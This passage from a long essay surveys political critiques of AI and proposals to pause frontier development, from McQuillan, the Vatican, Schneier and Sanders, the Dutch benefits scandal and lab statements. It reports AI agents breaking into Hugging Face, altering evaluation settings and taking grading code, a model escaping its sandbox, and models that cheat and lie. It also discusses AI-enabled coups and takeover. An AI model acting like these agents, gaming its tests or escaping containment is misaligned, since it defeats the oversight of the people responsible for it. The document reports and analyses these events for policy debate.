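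His argument is stronger as a claim about how easy it is to exclude people. Excluding them by hand takes staff, who get tired, make exceptions and sometimes leak documents. A classifier makes exclusion easier, so a government already inclined to exclude people will exclude more of them.

### Refusal and decomputing

The usual response to harms like these is to test the model for bias, explain its scores and keep an official in charge. McQuillan would rather people refuse to build, buy or use such systems at all. He argues that AI takes existing conditions as given and presents the people who suffer from them as defective. A fairer model would still do this. If a town has 1,000 homeless families and 200 flats, an unbiased ranking allocates the flats more fairly, but it may also make the shortage look like a technical matter that experts have handled.

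McQuillan (2026), in *AI, Decomputing and the Interregnum*, gives the positive side of refusal the name "decomputing". It draws on three ideas:

- degrowth, the planned shrinking of production and consumption;
- deautomatisation, which means giving people back the decisions that machines have taken over;
- "convivial" technology, a term from the social critic Ivan Illich, who used it in 1973 for tools that people can turn to their own purposes without depending on experts.

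A bicycle is convivial in Illich's sense, but a chatbot in a distant data centre isn't. McQuillan calls decomputing "prefigurative", meaning that people start living now the way they want society to work later. Decomputing therefore has a practical advantage over Heinberg's treaty, because a school or trade union can refuse AI immediately, without waiting for China to agree.

McQuillan also rejects "digital sovereignty", the policy of building national AI to avoid depending on American companies. He argues that it leaves the underlying politics intact and helps an emerging "technofascism". In *AI Infrastructures, Total Mobilisation and Decomputing*, McQuillan (2025) objects to the electricity data centres use and also blames AI infrastructure for degrading work and social relations.

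In *Resisting the Techno-Fascist Takeover*, McQuillan argues that present institutions are easy to replace with AI because they already depend on centralisation and abstraction. He points to the Department of Government Efficiency, which the second Trump administration set up. Even a successful ban on AI would leave this problem largely unsolved, because an office that treats people as entries in a table could keep doing so with a spreadsheet.

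McQuillan's case for refusal rests partly on the claim that AI doesn't work. *AI is a Morbid Symptom of the Interregnum*, the abstract of a talk by McQuillan (2026), describes it as "functionally incapable of delivering on its claims". As a statement about AI in general, this is false. AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis and writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so it does much of what its makers say it does.

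The claim is much more plausible for systems that predict how individual lives will go. In 2020 Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported on a competition in which 160 teams used thousands of facts about more than 4,000 American families to predict six outcomes, such as a child's school grades or a family's eviction. The best models were not very accurate and only slightly beat a simple formula that used four facts. In 2023 the news site The Markup checked 23,631 crime forecasts that the company Geolitica, formerly PredPol, had made for police in Plainfield, New Jersey, and found that fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted kind. Language models have improved greatly since then, but a family's future depends on accidents that aren't in any dataset.

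The most awkward objection to refusal is that human officials also sort people opaquely, and may do it worse. An auditor can run a model on 10,000 invented applicants who differ only in nationality and see exactly what changes, but nobody can test a caseworker this way. Refusing the model helps claimants only if what replaces it is better, so refusal has to come with more staff, simpler benefits or a right to a hearing. McQuillan would agree, since he wants to change society as well as reduce computing. But a town council with a fixed budget may go back to caseworkers without making any of these improvements.

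### Disarming AI

Pope Leo XIV shares many of the same worries but reaches a more hopeful conclusion. His encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching, is about "safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence" (Holy See Press Office, *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). He signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical responding to the industrial revolution.

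The anniversary helps explain the approach. In his 1891 encyclical, Leo XIII described factory workers living in misery and called for wages that could support a worker, the right to form workers' associations and laws to protect the poor. He didn't call for the factories to close. Leo XIV told the cardinals in May 2025, two days after his election, that he had chosen his name mainly because of that encyclical, since AI posed new challenges to "human dignity, justice and labour".

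*Antiqua et Nova*, a note that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025 under Pope Francis, treats AI as a product of human creativity that people can direct to good or bad ends. It accepts that AI can take over dull tasks, but warns that AI can also deskill workers, put them under surveillance and make them work at the machine's pace. It asks people to check AI-generated material before sharing it, because a society starts to break down when people can't trust what they see. It also says that a machine can imitate empathy but cannot feel it, and that nobody should pass off an AI as a person.

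*Magnifica Humanitas* asks for AI to be "disarmed". The word implies that something worth keeping will remain, as a country does after it gives up its weapons. Weinberg replies that nobody can disarm a thing that is a weapon by nature. That assumes nothing worth keeping would remain, which is hard to believe of most narrow AI.

This position explains why the same model can be welcome in one place and degrading in another, which is harder to explain under the other positions. It also supports some outright bans. If care for the lonely requires another person, better aims won't fix a chatbot that people use as a substitute for friends. Pope Francis told the G7 leaders in June 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

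Good aims for AI are easy to announce but hard to enforce, and nobody who sells AI claims to be against human dignity. Factory conditions improved after 1891 partly because workers could strike, and owners who needed them had to bargain. If AI can do their jobs, workers lose that power, so the comparison with the industrial revolution is less reassuring than it looks.

For now, bargaining sometimes works. After a strike of almost five months in 2023, Hollywood's screenwriters won a contract under which studios can't credit AI as a writer or require screenwriters to use it, though writers may use it if the studio agrees. The contract left the technology as it was but changed who decides how to use it.

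### The doctor's assistant

The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders think AI's owners are the main problem. In *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (August 2026), they distinguish technological problems from problems of incentives. Engineers can work on the technological problems, such as models that confuse facts or fall for stupid tricks. The questions about incentives include who gets the benefits, who pays for the electricity and whether publishers lose their income.

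Their best example is an AI assistant for a doctor. It could give her more time to listen to patients and explain things to them. Or the managers of the practice could give her five times as many patients and fire the other four doctors. If each doctor had been seeing 20 patients in an eight-hour day, for 24 minutes each, she would now see 100 for just under five minutes each. The software may be identical in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

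The example is convincing but incomplete. McQuillan could point out that the assistant makes the second practice possible. Before it existed, a manager who wanted one doctor to do the work of five would have failed, however greedy he was. Removing either the tool or the manager would prevent the harm. Schneier and Sanders would rather change the manager's incentives, so that the practice that uses the tool well can keep it.

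They also argue that AI doesn't have to be built the way the big American companies build it. The technology doesn't require a company to constantly retrain ever larger models or to run one on every web search. They say Chinese developers are giving away smaller, cheaper models, some of which run on personal computers. Their favourite example is Apertus, a language model that Swiss universities, research funders and supercomputing centres made for the public. They say it was trained with hydropower on existing public computers, using only data licensed for the purpose.

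The description of Apertus's training data is a little generous. When the Swiss developers released the model in September 2025, they said they had used publicly available data and respected the wishes of websites that had opted out of AI training, which is a lower standard than holding a licence. Apertus proves that a public institution can build a useful model without a profit motive, but it was well behind the best commercial models, so it doesn't prove that public models can compete for users. Its public origin also doesn't stop a private firm from downloading the weights and using the model to sack doctors.

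Technological problems are also hard to separate from incentive problems. Schneier and Sanders class *sycophancy*, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, as a technological problem. Yet they also say that developers choose to train models to flatter because users like it, which makes it an incentive problem too.

They oppose pauses in AI research and moratoria on data centres, which they think do not address the larger social problems. Instead, they want companies to pay the full energy and environmental costs of AI, governments to tax and redistribute the profits, stronger antitrust enforcement, and a legal duty for corporations to serve more than their majority shareholders. These are old proposals with powerful opponents. An abolitionist could fairly say that a plan that depends on reforming capitalism isn't obviously more realistic than a ban.

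### Technologies that require a form of power

The claim that AI is political can mean quite different things, and the American political theorist Langdon Winner offered a way to tell them apart in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980). He begins with technologies that are political because of how somebody designed or used them. In the 1880s the owner of a Chicago reaper factory installed new moulding machines that unskilled men could operate. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, but they let him get rid of the skilled workers who had organised a union. He abandoned the machines after about three years, when the union was gone. The same machines might have been harmless under a different owner.

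Winner argued that other technologies are political by nature, a claim he divided into a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, a technology requires a certain form of power. His example is the atom bomb, which no society can leave unguarded, so anyone who has one needs a strict, secretive chain of command. In the weak version, a technology is more compatible with one form of power than another but doesn't require it. Many people say that solar panels suit local control because a household can own one, but a central utility can also own a million of them.

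Winner also asked how far a technology's requirement for authority extends. A ship in a storm may need a captain whom everybody obeys, but it doesn't follow that the country that owns the ship needs a dictator.

In his most famous example, Langdon Winner wrote that Robert Moses, who planned New York's roads, had built low bridges on Long Island so that buses, and therefore poor and black people, could not reach the beaches. The sociologist Bernward Joerges objected in 1999 that the law already kept buses off those parkways. If so, the bridges excluded few people whom the law didn't already exclude, although a bridge is harder to remove than a law. Arguments about AI often depend on the same question of whether the harm comes from the technology itself or from the people who control it.

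Very little AI *requires* a form of power in Winner's strong sense. Rain forecasting doesn't, and neither does a small open-weight model, which a clinic or a scammer can run on a desktop computer. Training a frontier model, however, requires a great deal of money and thousands of chips under one management. As with the ship, this determines how the laboratory must work, but either a company or a public body could own it. Few organisations can pay for the training, which encourages concentrated ownership.

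Citywide face recognition comes closer to the strong sense. It needs a central database of faces and a network of cameras, and whoever runs it can follow anyone. A parliament can forbid the police to do this, but the capacity remains if a later government repeals the law. Scoring systems for welfare or policing fit the weaker sense. They suit any large office that keeps standardized records and has authority over the people in them.

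Superintelligence might be like the atomic bomb. If a stolen copy could kill millions of people, its owner would have to guard it with secrecy and surveillance, whatever their politics. Winner discussed a similar worry about plutonium in the 1970s, that fear of theft would lead governments to set aside civil liberties.

AI may also suit concentrated power because it could make rulers less dependent on other people. Rulers have always needed soldiers, clerks and tax collectors, any of whom can refuse an order. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this check by doing these people's work. To some critics of AI, this seems a matter for law, since legislators could require military and government systems to refuse illegal orders. But legislators would have to act before anyone seized power.

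### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

Between about 2005 and 2019 the Dutch tax office wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. The scandal is a good test of these views because investigators have documented both the software and the rules around it.

Under a scheme that began in 2005, the state paid part of families' childcare costs in advance, calculated the correct amount later and reclaimed any overpayment. The poorest families got up to 96% of their costs and high earners got 33.3%. The government became much harsher about suspected fraud from 2011, and the tax office began using a "risk classification model" in 2013.

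Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reconstructs how the model worked. The tax office built it by comparing correct past applications with incorrect ones. The model scored each application by adding up points for several dozen risk factors. One factor was citizenship, and applicants who weren't Dutch citizens got higher scores. The system approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to a civil servant, who received no explanation of the score. Payments stopped as soon as the model selected a parent. Part of the model was self-learning, so it counts as narrow AI.

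The rules allowed the tax office to reclaim the entire benefit over a missing signature or a late payment of the parent's own share. For example, a poor family with childcare costs of €12,500 a year received 96% of that, or €12,000, and owed the remaining €500 itself. If it paid only €300 of its share, a proportionate rule would recalculate the benefit on the €12,300 actually spent and reclaim €192, but the tax office could demand the whole €12,000. A rich family with the same costs would have received about €4,170, so even without an algorithm, the rule could make the poor family repay nearly three times as much for the same mistake.

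Parents with the fraud label who owed more than €3,000 automatically got another label, for intent or gross negligence, which barred them from repaying in instalments. The tax office also had to prove that its fraud detection paid for itself, so it had a reason to take as much money as it could. Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer. OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* reports that couples separated, some people died by suicide, and the overwhelming majority of the victims had immigrant backgrounds.

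By 31 December 2025, 69,577 parents had applied for redress and officials had recognised 43,753 of them as wronged, according to the Dutch finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026). The figures include parents whom the model never selected. The government told the Dutch senate that compensation had reached more than €1.7 billion (Eerste Kamer, 2026).

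The ministry's figures also show how much a proper hearing matters. Officials first checked each parent's case quickly, then carried out a fuller review in which the parent could explain what had happened. About 14,740 of the recognised victims, roughly a third, had failed the quick check.

In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found the tax office's handling of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. That December a parliamentary committee called the affair an "unprecedented injustice". It criticised ministers, the tax office, parliament for passing the harsh law, and the administrative courts for upholding the all-or-nothing reading of it for years. The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

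In its summary of the parliamentary findings, DutchNews.nl (2024) says algorithms played a "key part" in the scandal. Amnesty International calls the model a "small but important" aspect, even though it had every reason to stress the software. Amnesty's judgement seems closer to the truth.

Nobody has measured how much of the harm came from the model. If the tax office had kept the rules but never had the model, it would have chosen fewer people, or different ones, and those it chose would still have lost everything over a missing signature. It also had other ways to choose. After an alert about 120 to 150 people of Ghanaian nationality, officials investigated all 6,047 applicants who shared it. They acted on prejudice and needed only a database search to find the applicants. In 2017, before the scandal became public, the National Ombudsman criticised the harsh treatment of 232 families whom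 a fraud team had picked out because of the childminding agency they used.

If the tax office had kept the model but followed proportionate rules, foreign parents would still have faced more checks than Dutch ones, which is unjust. But most of those with small errors would have received a modest bill and an explanation. The model influenced which parents were harmed, and even the staff could not see why it selected them, but the severity of the harm came mostly from the law and the administration.

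This case seems to support the view that control matters more than technology. But it is awkward for Schneier and Sanders, because the tax office had no shareholders. The pressure to recover money came from politicians who wanted to look tough on fraud, so public ownership evidently does not guarantee the common good.

Later events give McQuillan some support. In its report for 2023, the data regulator said that "very little has changed" and that the algorithm another agency used to look for fraud in student grants was discriminatory, DutchNews.nl reported. If an agency can keep using a biased fraud model after a government has fallen over another one, harm reduction is at least very slow. On the other hand, a court in The Hague stopped SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government records to look for welfare fraud, in February 2020 because it violated the right to privacy. That was an effective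 appeal against an opaque system, although campaigners had to bring the case.

Australia's "Robodebt" scheme shows that a government agency can treat people badly without machine learning. Abolishing AI would not have stopped the scheme, because it relied on simple averaging. From 2015 the welfare agency divided people's annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and demanded money back if the result didn't match what they had reported. A student who earned A$13,000 in six months of work and claimed benefits for the other six would seem to have earned A$500 every fortnight, even when she had no job. The scheme raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against some 433,000 people.

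### Choosing targets in war

Blame is divided differently in war, where speed matters more. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on Lavender, a system the Israeli army had used in Gaza. His six sources, all Israeli intelligence officers, said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, that the army knew that about 10% of these identifications were wrong, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each one before approving an attack. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

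If the sources are right, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have approved the entire list in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. The sources also said that commanders allowed the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. People set that limit and could have set it at zero, but without the software they could hardly have produced so many names so quickly. The technology deserves a larger share of the blame here than in the Dutch case, because the number of targets was a large part of the harm.

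In Ukraine's war with Russia, circumstances almost force an army to hand over control to software. Jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot, often in the last seconds of flight, so both sides have fitted drones with software that steers them to the target without the pilot. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, reported in March 2025 that such guidance could raise the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. A person still usually picks the target. An army that insisted on human control until impact would lose most of its drones, which puts this use close to Winner's strong sense. A treaty binding both sides could relieve this pressure, but changing who owns the technology could not.

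### Evidence that would favour each view

Similar harms under very different owners would support McQuillan. There is already some evidence of this. A private American company supplied NarxCare and a Dutch public agency ran the benefits model, and in both cases people lost something important because of a score they couldn't question. The evidence would be much stronger if the harm continued where claimants had a quick hearing, proportionate penalties and a model that didn't use nationality. If the harm mostly disappeared under those conditions, refusal would be a more drastic remedy than necessary.

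A more direct test would use the score to offer help. An agency could use a model to find families likely to make mistakes on the form, then send a caseworker to help them fill it in. Many of the predictions would still be wrong, but an honest family would lose an hour instead of its home. McQuillan's argument implies that an agency short of money will eventually turn such a tool against the people it serves, so researchers would need to keep studying it through a few budget cuts.

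Schneier and Sanders's claim would be fairly easy to test in medicine. Researchers could give the same AI assistant to practices that are paid per patient and to practices whose doctors earn a fixed salary, then compare appointment lengths and the number of doctors after a few years. A large difference would show that incentives decide the outcome. If managers cut staff equally in both, the tool would be a more likely cause.

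The Vatican's view depends on whether societies can enforce good aims. The screenwriters' contract is encouraging, but it covers one well-organised profession in a rich industry. If warehouse workers or call-centre staff, who are easier to replace, also won a say over the AI they work with and kept it as the systems improved, the comparison with 1891 would look sound. If only people whom AI could not yet replace won such terms, each profession would probably lose its protection as AI learned to do its work.

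## Moratorium proposals from researchers and laboratory staff

Most AI researchers who have asked for a halt worry about *alignment*, the problem of making an AI much more capable than people reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. Nobody yet knows how to do this, and a public laboratory would face the problem as much as a private one. These researchers mostly want time to solve it, but they disagree about how much time, which systems a halt should cover, and who would make developers comply.

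### The 2023 letter and Yudkowsky's answer

The Future of Life Institute published an open letter in March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The signers called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They feared propaganda, job losses and a loss of control over civilisation. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety rules, and independent auditors would check them. If the laboratories didn't agree to pause quickly, the signers wanted governments to impose a moratorium. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk.

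The phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" was hard to define precisely. The institute suggested using training compute as a proxy for power, but OpenAI had kept GPT-4's compute secret, so no other laboratory could know exactly what the limit was. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He added that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time.

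No laboratory announced a pause, and Google said in May 2023 that it was training its Gemini model. Governments did adopt compute thresholds, but to trigger regulatory requirements rather than a pause. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, an order President Trump revoked in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

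Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little. In his *Time* article that month he predicted that a superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would most likely kill everyone on Earth. Getting from the first ideas about AI to GPT-4 had taken more than 60 years, and he thought that making superhuman AI safe could take at least half as long. He therefore wanted an indefinite halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies.

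His enforcement plan caused the most argument. Governments would track every graphics processor sold (the chips that train AI) and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, even at the risk of war. This follows from his premises, since war is better than extinction. But it could require a government to bomb another country because of a forecast that most governments in 2023 did not share. Campaign groups such as PauseAI later took up milder versions of the demand.

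### Caps and conditions

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposed numerical limits on AI in his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argued that the danger comes from combining autonomy, generality and intelligence in one system. He would still allow a program that predicts protein structures, because it is highly capable at its task but neither general nor autonomous. He wanted governments to "close the gates" to systems with all three properties, which he thought could replace people and escape their control.

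Aguirre would cap training at 10²⁷ operations and the speed of running a model at 10²⁰ operations a second. The speed limit is about what 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can do at full speed. Governments would enforce the caps partly through chips that stop working without permission. Developers of systems with all three properties would be liable for any harm, even if they had not been negligent. Aguirre set no date for lifting the restrictions.

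His training cap is about 50 times the compute that the research group Epoch AI estimates for GPT-4, so it would not have restricted any model that existed in 2025. That made the plan easier to accept, but the plan also assumed that no model trained below the cap could cause a catastrophe.

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* (October 2025) calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control. The statement does not specify an enforcer or a measurable limit. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump.

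The condition about public support is unusual because most proposals leave the decision to resume with experts or governments. Under this one, the public could keep the ban even if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, so someone who opposes AI for the sake of the common good could also support the proposal. But nobody has said who would judge whether either condition is met, how many scientists make a consensus, or whether the public of one country could decide for the rest.

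### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, turned his demand into a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They argue that nobody can edit a model's weights to install a chosen goal, and that current models cheat at tasks and lie to users even though their developers try to prevent it.

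They also argue that a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, since governments take strict action against far smaller risks in the nuclear industry. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers from leading AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more if AI came to outperform people at everything. Most of those researchers therefore put it below 10%, but even a 2% chance of extinction would justify a great deal of caution.

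The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states. The council would start with only two members because a small group can change the rules quickly.

The main rule sets two limits on training compute. Nobody could train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations. Developers using between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and have to accept monitoring, and anyone could train with less than 10²². People could keep using existing models.

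The upper limit is a thousandth of Aguirre's. The agreement would have forbidden both DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model that took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous. They chose a low limit because one set too high could be fatal.

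Inspectors would enforce the limits by controlling chips. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or chips of equal power, outside a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 does about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training, and perhaps half that in practice. At that speed, 16 of them would reach the lower limit in about two weeks and the upper one in about four years. The rule would therefore not affect small laboratories, and someone who hid a few chips could do little with them.

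Police and intelligence agencies would look for existing chips using sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. New chips are easier to track because few factories make them. Inspectors would then check what the chips were doing, especially whether they were running a finished model or training a new one. They would need constant physical access at first. The coalition would also develop tamper-resistant devices to report how the chips were being used.

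Limits on compute alone would soon fail, because researchers keep finding more efficient ways to train. The compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a level that takes 10²⁴ operations to reach today would take 10²² in a little over four years. A run of that size would not need approval, and the 16 unmonitored chips could finish it in two weeks.

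The coalition would therefore also restrict research into better methods for general AI, and into anything that would defeat the inspections. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea", but they see no alternative. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, so governments could check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Inspectors would allow only methods from an approved list in approved training runs. Work on specific uses, such as self-driving cars, would continue.

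The restrictions on research are the hardest part to enforce, because a leaked idea can spread to every laboratory in the world, unlike a smuggled chip. Progress also comes in jumps. The *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. One discovery of that size would use up nearly two years of the safety margin.

Countries outside the agreement would face export controls on chips and the machines that make them. A country or company that broke the rules would first face diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If those failed, members could use "other means at their disposal to disrupt, slow, or impede ASI [artificial superintelligence] development". That wording seems broad enough to include the airstrikes Yudkowsky has proposed.

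The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it when researchers have been solving alignment problems successfully for years and agree on which methods work, when governments can prevent misuse, and when a globally monitored project to build AI cautiously is in place. Leaders could add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

They accept that the agreement would deprive the world of some useful AI, give up the American lead and create powers that a government could abuse. They reply to the last point that without a halt, superintelligence might leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. That is persuasive if superintelligence is near. Somebody who thinks it is a century away would compare the agreement with ordinary life, and keeping files on thousands of scientists would then look much worse.

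The draft would control training but let people run existing models freely. Scher and colleagues warned that this would stop being enough once AI could substantially automate AI research, because governments would then also have to control how models are used, which is more invasive. They wrote in late 2025 that their plan would work if governments adopted it immediately. A year later, AI does a growing share of the leading laboratories' research, so a government that adopted the draft now would probably also have to restrict what laboratories do with their existing models.

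### Laboratory staff ask for a way to slow down

In *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic on 4 June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, and that its success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks had risen by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%. People were still better at choosing what to work on. But Favaro and Clark thought that AI might soon build its own successors, and that small faults in today's models could then compound from one generation to the next until people lost control.

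Favaro and Clark wrote that it would be good for the world to "have the option" to slow down or pause AI development for a time, and that Anthropic expected to do so if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Fortune (2026) overstated this when it reported that Anthropic was "urging an industrywide pause". Scientific American more accurately described it as a call to be ready to slow down. The offer sets no date or threshold. Well-funded laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check on the others.

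In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which gave the debate its first large example of AI acting together against its instructions. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills on a task unrelated to Hugging Face. METR concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how OpenAI scored the test. On 19 July five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's research computers, changed the evaluation's settings and took private grading code, according to an OpenAI account that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *AI #195* (November 2026). Nobody was hurt and the damage was small.

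Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, said he changed his mind about slowing down because of the break-in and because AI had begun to speed up its own development. He emphasised that some agents in the break-in had sacrificed themselves so the group could succeed. He feared that a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over computers across the internet within 6 to 12 months and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He didn't explain how he got those figures. The break-in is still better evidence than anything people had in 2023, when warnings about conspiring agents relied mostly on theory.

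Also in July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for controlling the pace of automated AI development, because competition prevents any single company or country from slowing down alone. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Their signatures carry weight because they know the systems well and could lose a lot from a real halt. But the statement was also easy for employees and chief executives to sign because it would not stop any of their work.

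Amodei went further in September with a three-step plan. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to allow whatever its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would help them do this, because rivals may break competition law if they agree to slow down by themselves. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Training would continue throughout. Amodei hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of ability.

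Amodei still thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers would not have known what to do with the time. The models of that year could not act as agents or deceive people in any sustained way. He wrote that studying them to learn how to align later ones was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a good point about alignment research, but the signers of the 2023 letter also wanted time for outside audits and shared safety rules, which Amodei himself was proposing three years later. That work could have begun without a dangerous model to study.

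The value of an extra year depends partly on how much safety research AI can do. Anthropic described an experiment in which Claude agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% of it with 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. Their method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

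Scher and colleagues doubt that automating alignment research will make a short pause sufficient. An AI weak enough to be safe may be unable to solve alignment, and one strong enough to solve it may not be trustworthy. The experiment suggests that the first worry is less serious than it looked in 2025. It doesn't help much with the second, because it relied on a human-written scoring system to show whether the agents had succeeded, and nobody has such a system for judging whether a superintelligence is safe.

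### What the companies actually stopped

OpenAI has halted some training twice. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company announced one of these pauses on 18 August 2026, after an unreleased model escaped from its *sandbox*, the sealed environment in which developers test a model. *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (Axios, August 2026) added that this pause would last two weeks and cover some *reinforcement learning*, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward.

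In the second pause, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing tasks but did not meet the company's standard for avoiding unauthorised behaviour.

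Some changes outlasted the pause. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes frontier training without live internet access, and a central system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the pause, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. These are real improvements, but OpenAI decided for itself when it was confident enough to resume, and it did so after 11 days.

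On 30 November 2026, both companies made announcements within hours of each other. Anthropic postponed the start of *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model from November to January. Amodei said that the company needed the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and that no particular incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff to projects such as alignment, as Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. The rest of the company's research and development continued.

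Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on improving later models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Amodei sees this as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. It is a very small step, because if a new model lets researchers work 20% faster than the old one, they would lose less than three days of work by waiting two weeks to use it.

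Amodei (2026) rejected a moratorium in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes that developers can build it safely. He instead proposed laws requiring risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement and some control over the pace of frontier development. His rejection of a pause seems at odds with his company's statement in June that it expected to pause if others did. He may have meant only a general or one-sided halt, but he didn't say so.

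OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposes limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and developers would have to show that their safeguards worked before passing each threshold. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. They say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up that control. They also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

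A week earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested *perplexity* as the shared measure for such limits (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how uncertain a language model is about the next word of a text, and it is lower for better models. It equals one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words that actually came next. If the model gave two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, the same as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time.

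A limit on perplexity would not weaken by a factor of three each year, as a limit on compute would, because perplexity falls whether a developer uses more chips or a better method. But reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking without lowering its perplexity. Perplexity is also a poor guide to how models compare with people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that people were worse than even small language models at predicting the next word, though those models could not do ordinary jobs such as running a shop.

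Downes (2026) called OpenAI's statement a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, in a short commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*. He will be right if the companies that have to obey the limits can also raise them. If a government or an independent body set the limits, the same proposal could become a moratorium in practice, since training would stop at each threshold until the developer proved its case.

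### Self-interest

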